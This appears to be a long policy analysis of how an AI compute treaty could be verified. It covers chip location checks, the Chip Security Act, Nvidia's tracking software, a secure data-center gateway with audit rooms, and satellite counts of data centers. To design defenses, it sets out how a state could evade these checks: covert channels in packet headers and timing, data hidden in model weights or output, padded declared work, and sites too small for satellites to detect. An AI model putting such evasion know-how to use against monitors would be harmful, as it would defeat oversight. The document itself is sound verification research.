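The main US bill on tracking is the Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers from both parties introduced in the House in May 2025. That version would have required chipmakers to include location technology in a chip before exporting it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the bill on March 26, 2026.

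Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the text released on December 8 includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on the bill that week. The tracking requirements are therefore close to becoming law.

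Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out the details when he offered the measure as an amendment in June, though negotiators may have changed them since. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-center AI chips, to show whether anyone had illegally diverted them to a country such as China. The department could choose among several kinds, which disclose very different amounts:

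| Mechanism | What it would disclose |
|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | The address and the chips found there |
| Statements from a US-based or other approved company that controls the chips | That the company can account for all of them |
| Timed replies to a trusted server | The greatest possible distance from the server |
| Other methods the department accepts | Depends on the method |

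Checking location by delay is thus only one option. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a block on use in certain places, or physical changes to the chip. Software or firmware would be quicker to introduce than new hardware, but the signing key would have only the protection the chip already provides. The requirements would not apply to companies that only fabricate chips for others, such as TSMC.

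A less prominent clause, which matters more for a treaty, would allow the department to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip the measure covers. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a later treaty. It could, but the United States would hold a registry of chips in other countries while the measure exempted chips on its own soil. Rehman also objects that the "periodic" audits need not be random.

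Chipmakers have disagreed about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement the mandates, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

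### What Nvidia's software reveals

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would expand its export-control compliance programs. It will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia will also send inspectors to some sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

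Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays and telemetry (operating data from the servers) to assess whether chips are at their authorized locations. It covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is much more precise than an export check needs, for example to tell Malaysia from China, and for a large data center it may be almost as revealing as an address. Telemetry such as power use may also show how busy the chips are. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement.

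China has objected to the legislation mainly on economic grounds. In July 2026, after reports that three chip bills would go into the defense bill, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang accused the United States of politicizing trade and technology and said that disrupting supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu did not address location checks separately.

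Chinese regulators had raised a more specific concern a year earlier. In July 2025, after US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Even if no chip has a hidden off switch, China has good reason to worry about tracking, because the record in Huizenga's amendment could give the US government a partial list of Chinese computing sites. The record could cover legally exported chips as well as smuggled ones, and the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China.

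### From export control to mutual verification

Nvidia's system helps enforce only US export rules. Nvidia, a US company subject to US law, writes the software and collects the results, while the chip owners it checks are abroad. China could not use the system to learn anything about American chips, and the system does not cover chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that location checks could eventually support agreements that restrict advanced hardware to those who follow agreed standards. It also warns that such mechanisms could give governments new means of surveillance unless designers build in limits.

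The United States and China could adapt the method by each running a server at every measuring point, with the two servers side by side. Every chip would answer both, so neither state would have to trust the other's measurements. Both states would need to inspect the software, and no single vendor could be allowed to hold keys that let it sign false replies. In the satellite version, whoever operates the satellites could also authenticate false signals. A receiver could guard against this by requiring signals from American and Chinese satellites to agree, provided both countries offered authenticated signals.

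US export officials want to know that a chip is not in China, but under a mutual treaty both countries would have chips. A region check would then show only that a listed chip was still in its owner's territory, not whether it was taking part in a prohibited run. The check would be most useful alongside a chip ownership directory. If a listed chip stopped responding, inspectors could ask the owner to produce it at a neutral site, as in Shavit's scheme. They could then use fewer inspections to confirm that chips still exist, though they would still need random inspections to find out what the chips had been doing.

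### What a log of checks adds up to

A single reply within 10 milliseconds shows only that the chip is somewhere in a circle of about 7 million square kilometers. Repeated checks reveal more. Because network traffic can only delay a reply, the fastest of a thousand replies gives a much better estimate of the true distance than a typical one does. Fast replies to several servers narrow the area further. If the log eventually placed the chip within 20 miles of a point, an analyst with satellite images could search the remaining area, about 3,300 square kilometers, for buildings with large power connections and cooling equipment.

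The log could also reveal how many chips a site has. Suppose 5,000 chips always reply with nearly the same delay, then all stop replying in the same minute and return together an hour later. They are probably in one building that lost power. A group of new serial numbers appearing at once would show that a cluster had opened, and a group that moved between regions might indicate a military deployment or a sale. Even with the addresses removed, a rival could use this to rank targets and follow a country's buildup.

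An owner can obscure a chip's exact location by delaying each reply until shortly before the time limit. This is safe for the Verifier because it only makes the chip look farther away. The owner has to choose a separate delay for each server, because adding the same delay everywhere would leave the differences between the servers' times unchanged. Those differences would reveal the location, as they do for a satellite receiver. The parties could also agree that the servers keep only a pass or fail for each chip and delete the exact times.

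Even a list of passes and failures shows which chips exist and when they stop responding. The parties could seal the results with hash commitments and open a random sample, but someone would still have to run the servers and would see the replies arrive. The satellite method avoids this because the owner keeps the results until an inspector asks for them, but inspectors would learn about a missing chip much later.

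## Checking a known data center without reading its work

A location check shows roughly where a chip is without examining its work. At some of its data centers, a state could instead disclose the address and let the Verifier install equipment there, while keeping the work secret. This suits the largest campuses, because rivals can find them from satellite images anyway.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes equipment that hashes everything entering or leaving a data center. The Verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the Prover must produce the matching data and rerun the work behind them in a sealed room. Naci Cankaya, who also proposed the fingerprint of TSMC's chip record, fits this equipment into a larger design in a 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*.

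Someone who trains a prohibited model usually wants to get it out of the data center. The scheme is meant to ensure they can't do so unnoticed.

### The gateway

Cankaya and colleagues place a "Secure Gateway Device" on every link between the data center and the outside world. Each device sits just inside the point where the site removes the encryption used on the public internet, so it handles readable data. A large site would probably need many gateways, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

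Networks send data in packets, and each packet has a header with addresses and bookkeeping numbers. The sender can choose some of these numbers freely, so it could use them to send a secret message. For example, when a data center opens a connection, it picks a port number from about 28,000 options, and that choice could carry almost 15 bits. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because a sender could encode a message in the pauses between them.

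If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides produce them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it with a hash, and then both reveal their numbers. The gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random if at least one side chose randomly. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, so the packets don't have to wait for them.

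Finally, the gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the Verifier only the hashes. The groups must be large enough that the Verifier can't guess their contents. A language model picks each token (a word or part of one) from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so the Verifier could identify a one-token message by hashing every possibility and finding the match. Hashing 100 packets together makes such guessing infeasible.

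### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could trust to inspect warheads. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A factory can plant a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. The change adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

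The gateway avoids this problem with optical splitters. The simplest kind is a set of glass fibers fused together so that light entering one fiber continues into two. It contains no electronics, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope. Splitters let each side watch what the other's processors send without being able to interfere.

| Part of the gateway | What it could do wrong | How the other side would notice |
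|---|---|---|
| The Verifier's hash processor | Send out stolen data in place of hashes | The Prover gets a copy of everything sent and recalculates the hashes |
| The Prover's re-timer, which forwards the hashes | Change or drop some of them | The Verifier's processor gets a copy of what the re-timer forwards |
| The device that rewrites headers | Leave a hidden message in a header | Both sides know the agreed random numbers and see the rewritten packets |

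The Prover needs the re-timer because the Verifier's processor could send correct hashes and still hide information in tiny changes in the timing or brightness of its laser. The re-timer converts the light into an electrical signal and then generates new light from it, which removes those changes.

Each side still has to trust its own processors. That is a much easier requirement, since it can buy or build them at home.

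### One training job from log to re-run

Both of Cankaya's papers focus on chatbots answering users. This example adapts the scheme to training, with invented numbers. The cap is 10^25 FLOP. The Prover declares a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which takes nearly six days on 10,000 H100s at full speed, and divides it into 1,000 segments.

1. Before the run, the Prover sends hashes of the training program, the settings, the starting weights and the order of the data out through the gateway.
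2. The training data enters through the gateway, which hashes it. Both sides store these hashes and note when they arrived.
3. At the end of each segment, the Prover saves a checkpoint and sends out its hash. The finished weights also leave through the gateway.
4. The Prover keeps the data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which segment.
5. Weeks later, the Verifier asks to check segment 412. The request travels over a link that carries signals in only one direction.
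6. The Prover loads the checkpoint before that segment, its data and its settings into the audit room, where computers confirm that they match the recorded hashes.
7. The computers rerun the segment and compare the result with the next checkpoint.
8. They check that the declared total stays under the cap, and release either a pass or the hashes of the data in question.

Segment 412 contains 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which 64 H100s could rerun in about 22 hours at full speed. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments would cut the rerun time to just over two hours, but the Prover would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

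The check is fair to the Verifier because the Prover commits to every segment before learning which ones it will have to show. It is less clearly fair to the Prover, because in Cankaya's design the Verifier chooses the segments and could concentrate on the jobs that looked most interesting, although it would learn little more than whether they passed. The parties could instead select most segments with the coin-flip protocol that fills the packet headers and let the Verifier choose a few.

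Random checks are unlikely to catch a Prover that secretly trains a model far past the cap, invents a shorter training history, and joins that history to the model. Only the segment containing the join would fail a re-run, and a random sample of ten segments out of 1,000 would have a 1 percent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute, such as the one for unusual weight changes, on every segment.

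### The audit room

Shavit's proposed neutral cluster could be anywhere both sides accepted. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* puts the audit room inside the Prover's own data center, so that no confidential data leaves the site, even encrypted. A shared room elsewhere would mean fewer rooms to guard, but the Prover would have to send its model weights there.

The room contains at least three small clusters with no outside connection except the controlled links. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The clusters come from different suppliers and together might fill only three server racks. Splitters feed the same data to all of them, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers agree.

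A computer simple enough for its owner to trust completely would be far too slow to rerun AI training, so each party pairs a simple device with ordinary AI chips. The simple device sends the chips the inputs, then compares their output with the result the Prover claims. It doesn't send them the claimed result, so a compromised chip couldn't copy it to fake a match.

This room needs stricter protection than the rest of the site, because machines that the Verifier controls handle the Prover's weights there, and even a few leaked bits could matter. The Verifier's cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer, and the resulting disagreement between the clusters would block the result and so pass one bit to the outside. The parties would have to agree on how many such disagreements to tolerate.

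### What it would cost

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the salaries. So far they have only simulated the design in software, where it handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite headers at that speed, but they used a commercial network switch, which a treaty party might not trust.

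Cankaya and colleagues consider a full-scale site with 100,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation answering users around the clock. The site would send out about 320 gigabits of answers a second, which a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash using a fraction of its circuits. The Prover would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, requiring about €22.5 million in hard drives, which they put at under 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Their estimate of the data volume is deliberately high, since it assumes that every token travels in its own packet with 200 bytes of overhead and that nothing is compressed.

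The cost of monitoring training depends heavily on where the taps go. Little data crosses the site boundary during a training run, so a gateway there would have little traffic to handle. But if the parties also wanted to monitor the links between servers, a single tap could carry 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples.

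The estimate also leaves out the guards, cameras and sensors that make sure the gateway is the only way data can leave. Chips can leak data through other channels, such as radio or power lines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests jamming and filtering these channels until they carry less than a kilobit a second. Leaking a one-terabyte model at one kilobit a second would take about 250 years.

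### Messages hidden in legitimate output

A Prover can also hide data in the output that the gateway is supposed to let through. Re-runs don't reproduce a chatbot's answers exactly, so a checker has to accept small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these deviations could hide about 0.1 bits per token. That is very little for one user, but 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about a kilobit a day.

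The weak point in a training job is the finished model, because the Prover could hide data in its weights. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, and the Verifier accepts a re-run in which the last bit of each weight may differ. The Prover could then hide 125 gigabytes in those bits, enough for a second model with about 60 billion weights. Requiring re-runs to match exactly would prevent this. Exact matching matters more here than in Shavit's scheme, where inexact re-runs help a forger but don't let the Prover smuggle out a model.

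Cankaya argues that exact re-runs of a chatbot's work need no burdensome change to how the Prover operates. The Prover has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. With this record, software can reproduce the original rounding on different hardware, which Cankaya has demonstrated on a model with 4 billion parameters. Exact re-runs of training are harder, and the methods tried so far can make training several times slower.

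Reproducing another chip's arithmetic in software is also slow. An expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating AI chips costs on the order of 10,000 times as much as using them. At that rate, the 22-hour re-run of segment 412 would take about 25 years. The audit room would therefore need AI chips of the Prover's type to re-run whole segments, and could use emulation only to spot-check small pieces.

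### Work that never leaves the building

The gateway records only what crosses the boundary, so it cannot show what the chips computed inside. A Prover could train a prohibited model and use it in the same building, perhaps to design a weapon or improve its other models, and send out only a few kilobytes of conclusions. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to other checks.

The main remedy is to make the chip-hours add up, as in the standard registry scheme, so that the Prover can hide a run only by declaring false work. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at full speed. If the Verifier divides the declared work into equal pieces and reruns some at random, the arithmetic is the same as for chip inspections:

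| Hidden run (FLOP) | Share of the site's yearly capacity | Checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 32% | 8 |
| 10^26 | 3.2% | 93 |
| 10^25 | 0.32% | about 940 |
| 10^24 | 0.032% | about 9,400 |

These numbers assume that a re-run exposes every false piece. Baker and colleagues describe several ways the Prover could prevent that. It could declare the same job twice, pad a program with calculations that the chips never performed, or declare a job whose answer it can predict with little computation. In each case, the re-run would give the right result even though the chips had been free to do other work. The Verifier can search for duplicates, examine the code for useless steps, and demand intermediate results as well as final ones. Baker and colleagues consider padded code the hardest of these to detect.

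The Prover could also hide work by reporting busy chips as idle. Power meters can show whether those chips are running, but they measure computation only roughly. A chip may reach anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of its peak speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. A hidden 10^25 run would take less than half a percent of this site's capacity, which would easily fit within that uncertainty.

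### The earlier proposals and their six layers

The gateway builds on ideas from two 2025 reports. Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters" that record commitments to all of a cluster's traffic. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, included network taps as one of six verification layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and a cheater would have to defeat every layer in use.

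| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The Verifier may not trust the supplier, and nobody can repair flaws in finished chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Nobody has shown how to prove from the traffic that only the declared job ran |
| Analog sensors, combined with re-runs | Power use and similar readings | Wide margins of error |
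| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group could keep a secret |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in their answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues would put taps inside the data center, between servers or even individual chips, to reveal internal work that a gateway at the boundary misses. But a tap on every chip would mean redesigning some of the fastest and most closely guarded parts of the hardware. Baker and colleagues also want both sides to vet a common design for the taps, watch them being made, and take random samples apart. Cankaya's version needs joint inspection only for simple parts such as the splitters, which should make it quicker to agree on.

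The two reports also differ over who should look at the evidence. Baker and colleagues mainly consider automatic tests that release a verdict, but allow for human auditors who can follow up on a suspicion. They cite Harack and colleagues for the most extreme version, in which volunteer auditors would be physically isolated so they could not pass on what they saw.

Baker and colleagues do not estimate when the technical layers will be ready, and they have the same doubts about taps and sensors as about on-chip verification. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a large secret project would normally have many potential witnesses. This safeguard will weaken as AI does more of the engineering and fewer people are involved.

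Cankaya is more optimistic about timing and wants equipment that the parties could install within weeks or months, at less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, of the cost of the monitored hardware. These are design goals, and several basic questions are still open, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

### False alarms

The Verifier can't tell from a failed check alone whether the Prover cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software has a bug. The agreement will collapse if the Verifier treats every failure as a violation, but cheaters will claim a malfunction if it accepts that as an excuse.

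Honest failures therefore have to be extremely rare. With 3,000 checks a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false alarm about every three days, while one in a million would produce about one a year. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calls for long testing before deployment to learn what ordinary failures look like. It also calls for an agreed procedure that always establishes whether a failure was an error or deliberate cheating, but does not describe one.

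Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and then demand more intrusive checks at the site. If doubts remained, it could impose partial penalties or demand that the cluster pause. A pause seems especially useful because it stops a possible violation before anyone has proved it, though a Verifier could abuse it to slow a rival.

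### Jobs spread over several sites

When developers split a training run among several data centers, checking one site covers only part of the run. If every site involved has a gateway, the data that one site sends to another passes through two gateways. If both gateways group packets in the same way, the hash recorded on departure should match the one recorded on arrival. The Verifier could then add up the computation at all the sites and compare the total with the cap.

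Splitting a training job across sites might make re-runs easier. In some methods, each site trains alone for many steps and exchanges results only occasionally. An auditor could rerun one site's share between two exchanges without needing as much hardware as the whole cluster. But the auditor would need a record of exactly which results each site received and when.

A gateway is much less useful if the other site is undeclared. It might detect the declared site sending out weights or training results that the Prover could not explain. But Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on data smuggled in, and an undeclared site that trains a model by itself need not contact a monitored one.

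### Sites without a gateway

The decisive objection is that the Verifier learns nothing from the gateways about data centers it doesn't know exist. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If the Verifier has a 95 percent chance of catching a prohibited run at a declared site but only a 10 percent chance at a hidden one, its real chance of catching a cheater is about 10 percent.

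Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing power from their paper. Cankaya accepts that the larger design also fails if a government and its companies can build data centers in secret, but regards secret construction as an upstream problem that is more political than technical to solve. This is a reasonable division of the research, but it means gateways cannot support a treaty without an independent count of chips.

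With such a count, a state could disclose some sites and keep others secret. The Verifier would subtract the chips behind gateways from the state's total, and the remainder would limit the largest run the state could hide. About 31,700 H100s would need a year to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP, so a state with 5 million of them could keep roughly 30,000 at unlisted sites without giving the Verifier much cause for concern within the year. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, it could keep only about 300, hardly enough for one small military site.

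A state that wanted to hold back more chips would have to accept a different check on them. If it kept 200,000 at secret locations, they could reach 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. The state could install gateways at its commercial campuses and deliver a random sample of the secret chips to a neutral site, as Shavit proposes. The secret sites would need chips that log their work, but would not have to admit foreign equipment or visitors.

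## Finding chips that were already sold

To spot undeclared chips, a Verifier needs an independent count of all the chips a state has. That count can start at the fab for new chips, but for chips sold before an agreement, the Verifier has to reconstruct it from sales records, customs data and whatever is visible from outside.

Epoch AI already attempts such a count from public sources, without declarations or inspectors. Its results help show how much outsiders can learn, but a treaty would make the job harder because it could give owners a reason to hide their data centers. Most of the companies Epoch AI studies have no strong reason to hide theirs now, and some advertise them.

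### Counting from public sources

The figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026 (20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million with known owners and 15 percent at identified sites) come from this count. The 20.2 million covers sales through 2025. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. Inspectors therefore can't tell from the total how many devices to look for.

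The 15 percent figure is out of date. It probably dates from late 2025, when Epoch AI had found 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Coverage reached 26 percent at the end of March 2026 and 44 percent in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By December 3 it was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

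Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group starts its search for a site with news reports, company announcements and existing databases. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, researchers searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and the application may list the address, the owner and the generators' capacity.

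The researchers then use a building's cooling equipment to estimate how many chips it holds. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, which their model converts to 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow stated in a permit gives about 212 megawatts. They estimate the power of the computing equipment from the cooling capacity, then divide it by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

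Few estimates can be checked this well. Epoch AI expects a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. A site that appears to have 100,000 chips could therefore have 140,000, and the extra 40,000 would be more than enough for a year-long run of 10^27 FLOP. A Verifier can use outside estimates to decide where to send inspectors, but the inspectors still have to count the chips inside the building.

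### Huawei's site at Horinger

Most sites on Epoch AI's list are in the United States, where permits and company statements are plentiful. A site in China is a better test of what a rival could learn. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. At its full speed of 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second, the data center could reach 10^27 FLOP in 72 days.

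Satellite images showed that workers began clearing land in October 2023 and that the first building was running by June 2025. The researchers could tell that the cooling towers were on because spinning fans cause colored streaks in the images. For another building, they also noted cars parked in front. A local government notice helped them estimate when a further building would open. A Verifier watching this site would have had about 20 months' warning before the first chips started work.

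Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's report on the site. Epoch AI now puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, which would lower the share to 5.5 percent. Epoch AI thinks its record of the largest sites since 2024 probably lacks at least one, though sites of this size are hard to miss. It also thinks it may have overlooked a large facility outside the United States.

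### Known owners and missing chips

The count of owners is more complete than the count of sites, but less direct. Epoch AI estimates each company's share of sales from chipmakers' disclosures, earnings statements, press reports and analysts' research, rather than following individual chips. The 15.7 million H100-equivalents it has traced are computing power that a few large companies probably bought, but nobody has matched the chips' serial numbers to buildings.

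The other 4.5 million consist of 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies as a group and 3.36 million with other owners, some of them unknown. Still, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so a Verifier could account for most of the stock by examining their books.

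Smuggled chips are a harder problem, and the Chinese total excludes them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is around 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. That many H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in under 18 days if they all worked together, although buyers in China appear to have acquired many of the smuggled chips in small lots.

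The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations report leaving legal supply chains, then adjusts for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume each one handles. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000. Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

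One of its cases resembles the check a treaty inspector would make. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison didn't show where the other 50,000 or so were, and under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of them went to China.

A Verifier can also compare countries' customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such discrepancies can help a Verifier estimate how many chips a country has, but they don't show where the chips are.

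### The ten-megawatt limit

To find the building, the Verifier would need some physical sign of it. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones.

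Four sites are too few to establish a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But there is a physical reason to expect a limit near that size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A hall for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as many other buildings:

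| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where similar equipment is common | Most FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 3 × 10^25 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43 percent of US commercial buildings | 3 × 10^24 |

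The last column assumes each chip performs 10^15 operations per second. A site at the satellite limit could not reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year, but it could exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP in under two weeks. Even the smallest site in the table could exceed the lowest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, in about four months.

A cluster of 5,000 H100s is below the limit, since it would draw about 5 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, or about 6 with a more generous allowance for servers and networking. Epoch AI has a higher practical limit and warns that its list is missing many sites below 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Some large sites also have no visible cooling. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips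 draw more power.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can easily notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above that size, and most of them may not be doing AI work. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and the United States alone has millions of other commercial customers of roughly that size. The utility would also have to hand over its records, which a hostile state could forbid.

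Other sensors add little to a wide search. Training sends little data off the site, so someone monitoring the site's outside connections may see nothing unusual. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but are impractical for searching a country.

All these limits apply only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect one at the upper end to be difficult to hide.

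### Why the search fails first

Finding chips that were already sold is the only one of Koopmanschap and Barten's three tasks in which the Verifier doesn't know what it is looking for. A lower threshold means more work monitoring declared chips, but each chip is no harder to monitor. As a last resort, the parties could switch off declared facilities or halt production of new chips.

A search has no such fallback. As the threshold falls, each site becomes less distinctive and more buildings might contain one. Sources other than satellites also become less useful, because a smaller site has fewer employees who could report it, needs fewer permits and attracts less press coverage. But progress may be easier on the other two tasks, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that most research should go into detection.

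### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips partly because secret data centers are hard to find. They also cite the narrow supply chain and the spread of distributed training, and argue that chips are closer than buildings to what the rules are meant to govern. They consider chips the more reliable target but would still monitor data centers, and Epoch AI's success with the biggest campuses supports doing so.

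Distributed training makes it harder to find chips by searching for buildings, because the chips no longer need to be in one large building. In ordinary training, the chips combine their gradients after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, a full exchange would be 2 terabytes and would take 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If a step took 10 seconds, sites connected by such a link would spend most of their time waiting. The sites can instead train separately for, say, 500 steps and then merge their results. The exchange then adds only about 3 percent to the 5,000 seconds of training. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more computation to reach the same quality.

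Epoch AI says training across several campuses is uncommon today and has been demonstrated only below the frontier. This is weak reassurance for a treaty, because developers currently have good reason to keep their chips together. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to stay in a few big data centers while such runs are legal, and anyone breaking a ban to spread the work out. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each have as much computing power as one site at the satellite limit, and each would look like an ordinary commercial building.

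Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of declared chips and everything outside them. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow external link, fast enough to send text to users but too slow to exchange gradients. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the owner's code. The limit would have to tighten as developers learn to train with fewer exchanges, and it wouldn't affect chips that inspectors don't know about.

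### Fewer chips for the same result

A site under the 10-megawatt limit can also hold more computing power every year. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, while the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. These trends imply that the largest sites get about 40 percent more computing power from each megawatt every year. At Colossus 2's current ratio, 10 megawatts of computing equipment supports nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents, compared with fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's. For now, a satellite search would therefore leave less room for violations with Huawei's chips than with the newest American ones.

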